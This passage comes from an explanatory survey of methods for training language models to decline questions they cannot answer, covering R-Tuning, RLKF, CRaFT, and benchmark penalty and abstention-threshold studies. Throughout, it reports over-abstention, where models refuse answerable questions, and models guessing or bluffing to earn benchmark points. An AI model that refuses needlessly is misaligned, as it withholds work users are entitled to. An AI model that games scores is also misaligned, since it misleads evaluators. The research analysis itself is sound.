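| PPO | 76.47 | 65.21 | 35.90 | 23.13 | 40.57 | 42.08 | 92.66 |
| HIR | 75.91 | 72.30 | 27.36 | 15.40 | 48.55 | 56.90 | 98.96 |
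| Decline everything | 54.95 | 75.35 | 0 | 0 | 54.95 | 75.35 | 100 |

Fine-tuning raised the TRUTHFUL rate on TriviaQA by almost 8 percentage points over prompting, but lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 37.36% to 28.57%. The fine-tuned model declined to answer 43% of the known questions (19.24% of all questions). When it answered, it was right 83% of the time.

DPO recovered the lost answers and still declined more unknown questions than prompting did. It attempted 30% of the unknown questions, compared with 16% for fine-tuning. Some of DPO's attempts were correct and counted in its favour.

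The results on Natural Questions are weaker than they look. Every trained model beat prompting, but a model that declined every question would have beaten them all, with a TRUTHFUL rate of 75.35%. The trained models were far more useful than such a model because they answered 15–23% of the questions correctly. The TRUTHFUL rate doesn't reflect this difference because it penalizes a needless refusal as much as a wrong answer. High scores on ALCUNA are also weak evidence that the training helped, since prompting alone reached 91.67% and the collection has no answerable questions with which to measure over-abstention.

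Larger models did better. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 2's TRUTHFUL rate on TriviaQA was 75.35% with 13 billion parameters and 80.55% with 70 billion. Raising the cut-off made the trained model more cautious, with fewer correct answers and more justified refusals. It also raised the TRUTHFUL rate, though a stricter cut-off counts more questions as unknown, so refusing is correct more often.

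### R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty

Two months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had published a simpler method, R-Tuning, which asks the model each training question once and compares its answer with the reference. Each training example includes the reference answer, whether or not the model was right, followed by a question about whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. For *The Mill on the Floss*, the label would depend on which of the four novelists the model happened to name.

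A variant sorts the questions without reference answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions whose answers vary most, measured by entropy, are marked "I am unsure".

Zhang and colleagues scored the models on average precision, which is high when a model is right more often on the answers it is most confident in. On ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, they trained on half of the subject areas and tested on the other half. R-Tuning raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter model from 64.1%, with ordinary fine-tuning, to 77.3%. But it lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 78.1% to 74.6%.

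R-Tuning calls refusal a "meta-skill" because training on several kinds of task made models better at refusing on a task they had not seen. R-Tuned models also declined 91–97% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, compared with 17–28% for the original models, even though the original models were allowed to refuse. That test left out the answerable questions, so the higher rates could reflect either good judgement or a general habit of declining.

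Yang, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment for Honesty*, take their definition of honesty from the Analects of Confucius and measure the two kinds of failure separately. Like Cheng and colleagues, they sample several answers per question and adjust the target reply to the share that are correct. Their scores compare the model before and after training:

Prudence = D / (D + W)

Over-conservativeness = R / K

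Honesty = ½ × [prudence + (1 − over-conservativeness)]

The trained model declines D of the questions that the original model failed to answer correctly and gets W of them wrong. It also declines R of the K questions that the original model got right.

Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it declines 30 of the other 40 and gets 10 wrong, but it declines 12 of the 60 it used to get right. Its prudence is 75%, its over-conservativeness is 20% and its honesty score is 77.5%. Always answering or always declining gives an honesty score of 50%, whatever the mix of questions. The score therefore avoids the problem with the TRUTHFUL rate on Natural Questions.

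The honesty score still contains a hidden penalty for errors. Declining one more of the 40 failed questions adds 1/80 to the score, while declining one more of the 60 successes subtracts 1/120. The score therefore penalizes a wrong answer 1.5 times as much as it rewards a right one. For a model that had got 90 questions right, the ratio would be 9. A stronger model therefore has to be more cautious to score well, even if its users are no more vulnerable to mistakes.

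### Ranking a refusal between right and wrong

The pairs that Cheng and colleagues used only imply the three-level ordering. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explicitly aim for this ordering, in which a correct answer scores higher than a refusal and a refusal higher than a wrong answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Knowledge Feedback (RLKF), generates the rankings automatically instead of using paid human judges.

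The model answers each question several times, and the number of correct answers decides which pair goes into the training data:

- If every answer is correct, a correct answer ranks above a refusal.
- If some are correct, a correct answer ranks above a wrong one.
- If none is correct, a refusal ranks above a wrong answer.

A reward model learns first from ordinary judgements of helpfulness and then from these pairs. PPO trains the chat model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

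With four correct answers out of ten, the George Eliot question would produce a pair that ranks "George Eliot" above "Thomas Hardy", which would not teach the model whether to decline. When no reference answer is available, RLKF uses agreement among the answers, and ranks an answer above declining only if the most common one has more than half of the votes. "George Eliot" has four votes out of ten, so without a reference answer the same question would teach the model to decline.

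Rankings show which response is better but not by how much, and those differences determine how confident a model should be before it answers. Two reward models could therefore rank every pair of responses the same way, yet at a 40% chance of being right, one could favor answering and the other abstaining. Fixed numerical rewards specify the differences and so set the confidence threshold directly.

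The distances do appear in Xu and colleagues' evaluation measure. This reliability score is α × truthfulness + (1 − α) × accuracy, where truthfulness is the share of questions the model does not get wrong. The formula simplifies to accuracy plus α times the share of refusals, which is Moon's scale with α as the confidence threshold. In their main results, however, Xu and colleagues set α equal to the share of questions the model attempts. Each refusal then lowers the value of the others, and once a model declines more than half the questions, further refusals reduce its score even if they replace wrong answers.

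RLKF lowered the share of wrong answers on TriviaQA from 38.8% to 18.1%, compared with the same Llama 2 chat model without a system prompt. Correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, the score per 100 questions rose from 20 to 32.

Xu and colleagues also compared RLKF with supervised fine-tuning on arithmetic. Fine-tuning had the higher reliability score on new arithmetic problems, 61.2% against 56.5% for RLKF. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the fine-tuned model declined about 80% of the questions, which the researchers describe as overly conservative, while the RLKF model declined 43%. RLKF had an advantage on GSM8K because its training included questions from that set, without their answers, whereas the fine-tuned model had seen only arithmetic.

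Declining most of GSM8K was also sensible for such a weak model, since the best available policy was to decline everything. The fine-tuned model came closer to that policy than RLKF did. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the fine-tuned model scored −10.8 (4.7% right, 15.5% wrong) and RLKF scored −23.4 (17.0% right, 40.4% wrong).

### Learning what to decline from the topic

The main objection to all these methods is that a model may learn which kinds of question to decline without learning which questions it can answer correctly. If it usually fails at history and succeeds at science, it can reduce its training errors by declining history questions. It would then abstain on history questions it could answer correctly and answer science questions it should decline.

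Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They used Sentence-BERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters, which stores few facts but represents the subject and form of a sentence well. A classifier used its representation of each question to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with no information about Llama 3's internal state.

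On ParaRel, one of the collections in the R-Tuning study, this outside predictor had an AUROC of 0.83, while a classifier that read Llama 3's internal activity reached 0.89. When the test questions came from subject areas missing from the training data, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. The question therefore accounted for most of the second classifier's advantage over chance on familiar subjects, but a little over a third of it on unfamiliar ones.

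These figures weaken the case for strong claims of self-knowledge, but some information specific to the model remains. Seo and colleagues found more of it where the shortcuts were weaker. They tested classifiers, not models that had learned to say "I don't know", so the evidence about R-Tuning is indirect.

Cheng and colleagues tried to answer the objection by training Llama 2 on labels from other models. If it were learning only which questions are hard in general, another model's labels should work almost as well as its own. Instead, the TRUTHFUL rate fell from 74.75% with its own labels to 69.00% with labels from Mistral 7B and 61.92% with labels from Baichuan2 7B. But both of those sets marked more questions as unknown than Llama 2's own labels did, which the researchers say made the model more cautious. A cleaner test would use another model's labels with the same proportion of questions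 marked unknown.

Xu and colleagues point out that RLKF made their model decline more multiplication and division problems and fewer addition and subtraction problems. This is an improvement in behaviour, but one can tell from the question alone that multiplying long numbers is hard.

A designer who cares only about utility can ignore the source of an accurate estimate as long as users ask the kinds of questions found in the training set. The source matters on new subjects, where Sentence-BERT's predictions were not much better than chance.

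Even a model that does track what it knows may not be introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the work of Cheng and colleagues as evidence that models can learn their limits to some extent. It also notes that Claude's mechanism for recognising familiar names appears to operate separately from its retrieval of facts about them. A model could decide when to decline based on whether a name is familiar, without examining what it knows.

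*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) studies the connection between a model's answers and its self-knowledge by testing them separately. It uses one prompt to request an answer and another to ask only whether the model knows it, with versions in English, Chinese and Korean. A model with self-knowledge should respond "yes" to the second prompt for questions it gets right and "no" for the others, in any of the three languages.

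### Over-abstention and stale labels

An Idk dataset is labeled according to what a model knew before training, but the model changes during training. If it becomes able to answer a question halfway through, the label for that question is still to decline. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that these outdated labels contribute to over-abstention.

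To measure this, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on a small set of questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it on the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, its probability of choosing the right answer rose for up to 69% of the questions where that probability had been below one half. This figure overstates how many labels became outdated, because it counts any rise, even from 10% to 11%. On TriviaQA, which was scored by the share of correct answers out of ten, only 12–23% of such questions improved.

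Their second explanation is that similar questions often get opposite labels. A model may narrowly reach the cut-off on one question about a novelist and miss it on another. If both questions produce nearly the same internal activity, training the model to decline one also makes it decline the other.

Their method, CRaFT, deals with both problems by discarding examples. It drops unknown questions on which the model improved during the trial fine-tuning. Of the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the George Eliot question would count as unknown. CRaFT would probably keep it if its share of correct answers had fallen in the trial and drop it if that share had risen.

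The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, with scores calculated per 100 questions.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8 | 33.2 | 33.6 | −32.8 |
| Original, told that it may decline | 53.9 | 20.8 | 33.1 | −8.5 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers only | 55.0 | 38.1 | 16.9 | −59.3 |
| Fine-tuned with labels based on correctness | 45.4 | 13.2 | 32.2 | 5.8 |
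| Fine-tuned with CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

With a penalty of 1, none of the training raised the score. The original model, which answered everything, scored slightly higher than either version that had learned to decline. With a penalty of 3, only those two versions scored better than always abstaining. The benefit was clearer on MMLU, where CRaFT beat the original model by 10 points with a penalty of 1 and by 57 points with a penalty of 3.

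On TriviaQA, CRaFT did better than the simpler labels because it produced fewer wrong answers. It also produced slightly fewer right ones, so it improved the trade-off between the two but did not recover the right answers the model had lost. Part of that loss was unrelated to refusals, since fine-tuning on correct answers alone cut right answers from 66.8% to 55.0%.

Zhu and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues' results as a drop in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57%. This overstates the drop, because 45.05% is the share of questions that Llama 2 got right ten times out of ten, not its accuracy on the test. Compared with prompting, accuracy fell from 37.36% to 28.57%.

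Later methods make gentler corrections. *GRAIT* (2025) gives more weight in training to refusal examples that would push the model towards declining unknown questions without also pushing it towards declining known ones. The order of training may also matter. Son and colleagues found that teaching safety refusal before knowledge-based refusal harmed a model's accuracy. They suggest that safety training can suppress answers in general when knowledge-based refusal training follows it.

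PPO avoids part of the problem because it scores the replies the model gives during training. But the reward model learned from older replies, so it can keep rewarding refusals to questions the model can now answer. A developer can rebuild the dataset after each round of training, which requires sampling every question again.

Labels can also become wrong without any change in the model. A chatbot with a search engine may find an answer that it could not have given from memory, and an example that taught it to decline would then discourage it from answering. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adapts the training for this case. It uses R-Tuning alongside a method that puts retrieved documents into the training prompts, and sets the target to an answer or a refusal depending on whether the model can answer using its own knowledge and the documents.

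## Grading rules that reward or punish abstention

Developers usually show that a model has improved by comparing benchmark scores. Most benchmarks count only right answers, so a model that learns to abstain instead of guessing tends to score lower than before. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why hallucinations persist. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, produces errors for statistical reasons. Later training could teach the model to say "I do not know" instead, but the benchmarks developers use to judge their models give no credit for that answer.

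### Why pretraining produces errors

Models repeat some of the falsehoods in their training text. Kalai and colleagues rule out this cause of error by assuming that every statement in the training text is true. They then compare writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements would have to tell them apart from invalid ones, so models make errors in writing when validity is hard to judge.

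To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can take the test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are E plausible falsehoods, the model counts as judging a statement valid when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

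error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's outputs that are false, and the misclassification rate is the share of test statements it classifies incorrectly. V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, so the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. With 364 wrong dates, the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below the cut-off, so the model classifies them all as invalid. This misclassifies only the true half of the test, a rate of 50%. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate when it names a date is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

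The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each falsehood accounts for 1/(2E) of the test, but a model that wrongly accepts it writes it with a probability above 1/E. Valid statements that the model rejects also add to the error rate, because a calibrated model puts as much total probability below the cut-off as the training text does. Valid statements can take up only a little of that probability, since each gets at most 1/E, and the rest goes to falsehoods.

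The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down would fit the text better, and training adjusts the model to improve that fit.

This kind of calibration differs from the one the threshold rule needs, which is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that said "I do not know" whenever it was unsure would use the phrase far more often than it appears in the training text, so δ would be large, but the model would rarely be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider errors inevitable only for models that have had no further training. Their counterexample to the wider claim is a system with a calculator and a database of answers that says "I don't know"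 to everything else.

Adding abstentions to the training text does not solve the problem. A model that matches the text learns how often people decline a kind of question, but what those people didn't know differs from what the model doesn't know.

### Facts that appear only once

The rule of thumb that links hallucinated birthdays to the share of birthdays that appear only once comes from a more exact bound for arbitrary facts. With a probability of at least 99%,

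error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that give the only answer to their question, and E is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

The use of s goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of those are the only recorded member of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. In the same way, the share of facts that appear once indicates how many facts never appear, which the model can only guess.

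The other terms matter unless the training set is very large. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and no miscalibration, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but 8% for one million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate barely above s, so for large training sets the bound cannot be improved much.

Repetition in the training text does not guarantee accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 probably saw many examples of spelling in training, but when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task, since language models process text in fragments such as "EEP" rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

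References to books and articles are a harder case. Most publications appear in many places, so s should be low, yet models are known for inventing references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This is compatible with the bound, which gives only a minimum and does not predict how often models will invent references.

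### Why a guess never scores worse

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I do not know" earn 0. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore zero, and a model with any chance of being right maximises its expected score by answering. A model that guesses at 3,650 unknown birthdays can expect ten points, compared with none for answering "I do not know" each time.

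Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing. Automatic marking can strengthen this incentive. Many benchmarks use language models to mark answers, and these sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, so a detailed bluff may earn a point.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks to see how common this kind of grading is. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine several tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have influential leaderboards of their own.

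| Benchmark | Subject | Scoring method | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic checks on each instruction | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real user chats | Language model marks from 1 to 10 | Partial |
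| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with a reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing problems in real software | Whether the fix passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | Multiple choice or match with a reference answer | None |

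Even WildBench probably favours guessing over abstaining. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" may score below a partly invented answer, though they did not test how the grader behaves.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample. The wider HELM collection has hundreds of tests, and some of them, such as the social bias test BBQ, reward abstention. In one BBQ question, a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene after a bomb was planted, and the model must say who probably planted it. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Still, developers publicise the benchmarks in the table. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

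Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this is a poor substitute for a penalty on wrong answers. A model could give users only wrong answers and still have a calibration error of zero if it stated 0% confidence in each one.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more specialised hallucination tests will help while most prominent tests reward guessing, because a model that improves on one hallucination test may lose points on all the others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models used in training, which can reward confident detail over accuracy.

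### Two models that change places

OpenAI's post about the 2025 paper compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini almost always answers, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstains on about half of the questions. The first three rows below show the percentages that Kalai and colleagues report. The other rows show scores per 100 questions, calculated from those percentages with different penalties.

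| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 | 0 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 | 100 |
| Score, no penalty | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| Score, k = 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score, k = 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

o4-mini gets two more questions right than gpt-5-thinking-mini, so it is slightly more accurate, but it also gets 49 more wrong. Any penalty above 2/49 (about 0.04) per wrong answer therefore puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. A penalty of that size makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above about 4%. Someone who would prefer "I do not know" to an answer with a one-in-twenty chance of being right should choose gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1, both models score worse than one that never answers.

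In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison to test how much of the accuracy gap is due to abstention. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When both models were told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, and GPT-5-mini's error rate rose to 76.7%. Guessing on the questions it had declined added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, so those abstentions were worthwhile overall if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.1.

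These results show that accuracy can rank the wrong model first. They are weaker evidence that leaderboards cause hallucinations. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its accuracy on this test was lower than its predecessor's, so that score alone did not decide the release. The post says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and describes their effect as an incentive for developers. Measuring that effect would require evidence about how companies choose between candidate models.

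### Confidence targets in the instructions

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a scoring rule and instructions to each question. Under these instructions, the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. When t is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy and the model should give its best guess.

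India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Hallucination researchers had also used such penalties before Kalai and colleagues, who propose telling the model the penalty and applying it in benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench.

When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model's score depends on how well it guesses the marker's preferences as well as on what it knows. A model that answers at 60% confidence will do well if the penalty is 1 and badly if it is 9. If the instructions state the penalty, the same model can adjust its confidence threshold for answering, and one model could in principle be the best at every threshold.

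The 2026 paper calls questions with a stated scoring rule "open rubric" questions and tests whether such questions would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With the safeguard, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score per question without and with the safeguard.

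| Model | Ordinary accuracy, without → with check | Stated penalty of 1, without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, while one who used the stated penalty would adopt it. The check would also have helped under a hidden penalty of 1, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28, so the reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. Stating the penalty did help GPT-5 even without the check, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

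Kalai and colleagues also report that open rubrics favour the safeguard when there is no penalty. This result is less informative because they used a different procedure. The model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed, so the improvement shows only that a second attempt helps.

### Behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues say a model has behavioural calibration if, for every stated target t, it gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident. The system that was 30% sure of a birthday and 95% sure of the season should name the date when the target is 25%, say "some time in autumn" when the target is 90%, and abstain when the target is 99%.

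The test is to ask the same questions at several targets and compare the rates of right and wrong answers. The model never has to state a percentage, which avoids the problem of models that only ever say 90% or 95%. The number of ways to word a correct answer also doesn't matter, because the test measures the model's behavior and not the probability of a particular sentence.

A test should not pass a model on average accuracy alone. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a system that answered everything was 62% accurate, above a target of 50%, but it should have declined the 40 obscure questions. A good test also checks which questions the model answers and whether it answers fewer as the target rises.

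### Abstaining more without obeying the threshold

Moon made these further checks in a November 2026 study. The 12 model versions came from OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which ranges from popular to obscure subjects.

For a threshold t and n replies, the score is

U_t = [number right − t/(1 − t) × number wrong] / n

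At a threshold of 75%, all 12 versions scored below 0, which is the score for always abstaining. Moon varied the instructions to find out whether the models were following the rule at all.

On 500 of the questions, some prompts contained only the scoring rule, and others added an instruction to reply with just an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of questions the models declined.

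| Model | Rule only, t = 50% | Rule only, t = 90% | With added line, t = 50% | With added line, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, final version | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2, final version | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3, final version | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| Average of all 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |

At a threshold of 75%, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should also have raised abstention or left it unchanged, but abstention fell by 5.5 percentage points with the rule alone and by 0.8 with the added line. The models had mostly responded to the mention of "I abstain", so the jump from 20% to 91% does not show that they had become careful about errors.

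Decisions on individual questions support the same conclusion. A model with fixed confidence in an answer should not decline a question at a threshold of 75% and then answer it at 90%. With the rule alone, no fixed level of confidence could explain the models' decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40% for the final version of OLMo 3. The study could not rule out that stating a threshold changes a model's confidence.

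With the added line, the models' decisions were much more consistent, but mainly because they declined almost every question. Their adjusted confidence estimates suggest that they had a better than 50% chance of being right on many of the questions they declined. Moon took each model's P(True), its estimate of the probability that its answer was correct, and adjusted it using questions with known answers. Answering only when the adjusted estimate exceeded 50% gave a coverage of 46% and an average score of about 0.18, compared with 7% and 0.05 for the models' own decisions with the added line.

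At 75%, the outside threshold was not clearly better than the models' own decisions. When Moon adjusted the estimates on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, the score at 75% was lower than the score for always abstaining.

A model can also score well without following the stated threshold. An unfinished version of SmolLM3, tested separately, scored 0.16 at a threshold of 75%, which is better than always abstaining, but its abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold. Nearly all its replies reached the length limit, and the grader counted many of the cut-off replies as abstentions.

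Moon also tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the rule, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered about 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words. After training on four thresholds, the model answered steadily fewer questions as the threshold rose, but asking for a short reply still undid the abstention.

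Larger models may not fail in the same way. One of the additional models Moon tested, with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.33 at a threshold of 75%, well above the score for always abstaining. In the 2026 paper, frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds in all cases but one. Whatever the model, an evaluation should report how often it abstains, whether its decisions change with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer, as Moon recommends.

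### Objections to penalising errors

Benchmark makers generally want one number that ranks models, and accuracy provides it. A score with a penalty also does, but the ranking can depend on the penalty. The table below gives the four frontier models' average scores under stated penalties, without the consistency check. Kalai and colleagues warn that this was not a controlled comparison of the models, so the table is best read as an illustration.

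| Model | No penalty | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks first of the four models when errors carry no penalty and last when the penalty is 9, while Claude Opus 4.5 goes from last to first. A leaderboard could still publish an average, but the penalty of 9 would dominate an average of the raw scores. It makes more sense to average scores on the equivalent scale, where a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and an error earns 0. The average over the four columns is then 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.65 for Grok 4, 0.63 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.54 for always abstaining.

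An average hides the change of order, which a user with a particular threshold would want to know about. Publishing the separate scores alongside the average would take little space. Another option is to report both coverage and the risk of error among the answers given. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does this rather than treating lower coverage alone as a failure.

Another worry is that developers could raise a penalised score by making models always abstain, which scores higher than all four models in the table at penalties of 3 and 9. Always abstaining can never score above zero, though, so a model that answered only the questions it was sure enough about would do better. If always abstaining comes first, the other models are giving too many wrong answers. Including a zero-penalty condition in a benchmark also discourages constant abstention, because wrong answers lose no points there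 and a model that always abstains still scores zero.

The choice of scale affects how easily readers can spot this. When abstentions earn t, a model that always abstains scores 0.90 at a threshold of 90%, which looks impressive unless the benchmark lists that strategy as a baseline. On the penalty scale, the same model scores 0.

A more practical problem is deciding what counts as an abstention. For one reasoning model in Moon's study, a language model grader classified 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure" found 1%. If abstaining scores higher than a wrong answer, developers also have a reason to make models produce replies that a grader will count as abstentions. Requiring a fixed phrase would make grading easier, but Moon's results suggest that telling a model which phrase to use can change how often it abstains.

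The right penalty also depends on the user. The 2026 paper contrasts an invented expansion of an acronym, which may do little harm, with a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues reply that a benchmark does not need the correct penalty. Even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it, and testing several thresholds shows whether a model can adapt to different users.

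This reply leaves a gap between the test and ordinary use, as the 2026 paper acknowledges, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess whenever the user states none. Testing for that requires questions without a stated rule, graded with penalties that suit the context, as Lei and colleagues attempt in *UtilityBench*. Tests with stated thresholds measure whether a model can control its abstention, while tests without them measure whether it chooses a sensible level by default.

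### Whether benchmarks have changed

Some evaluations published since the 2025 paper penalize errors. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% whatever the question is about, which Kalai and colleagues consider arguably better than the usual threshold of zero. Newer research benchmarks such as *UtilityBench* also vary the penalty.

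The main benchmarks had not clearly followed by the spring of 2026. In April, Kalai and colleagues wrote that accuracy was still the dominant headline measure and that most popular benchmarks favoured guessing, although the leaderboards they examined dated from June 2025. They also noted that developers often report plain accuracy on SimpleQA, against its creators' intentions. It is unclear whether any of the ten benchmarks they surveyed had adopted a main score with a stated penalty by late 2026.

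## Reinforcement learning with three reward levels

Numerical rewards determine how confident a model must be for answering to be better than abstaining, which rankings leave open. A three-level (ternary) reward typically gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so the threshold is 50%. In reinforcement learning, a program scores replies the model writes during training, so the rewards reflect changes in what the model knows.

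### Scoring a group of replies

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward to get that reply's advantage. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An added KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from the starting model.

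The table shows the advantages in two groups of four replies.

| Replies in the group | Average reward | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One abstention, three errors | −0.75 | – | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Two correct, one abstention, one error | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |

An abstention earns 0 in both groups, but training makes it more likely only where the model's other attempts failed. Where the model often succeeds, a reward of 0 is below the group's average, so training makes abstention less likely.

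A right-or-wrong reward gives −1 to both abstentions and errors. All four replies in the group with three errors then earn −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In the group with two correct answers, the abstention gets the same negative advantage as the error. Because an abstention's advantage under this reward is never positive and sometimes negative, the model tends to stop abstaining.

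Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With one abstention and three errors, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the abstention's advantage becomes 1.73. If the penalty for an error were 9 points instead of 1, the advantage would be 6.75 before the division but still 1.73 afterward. Whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size.

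### TruthRL

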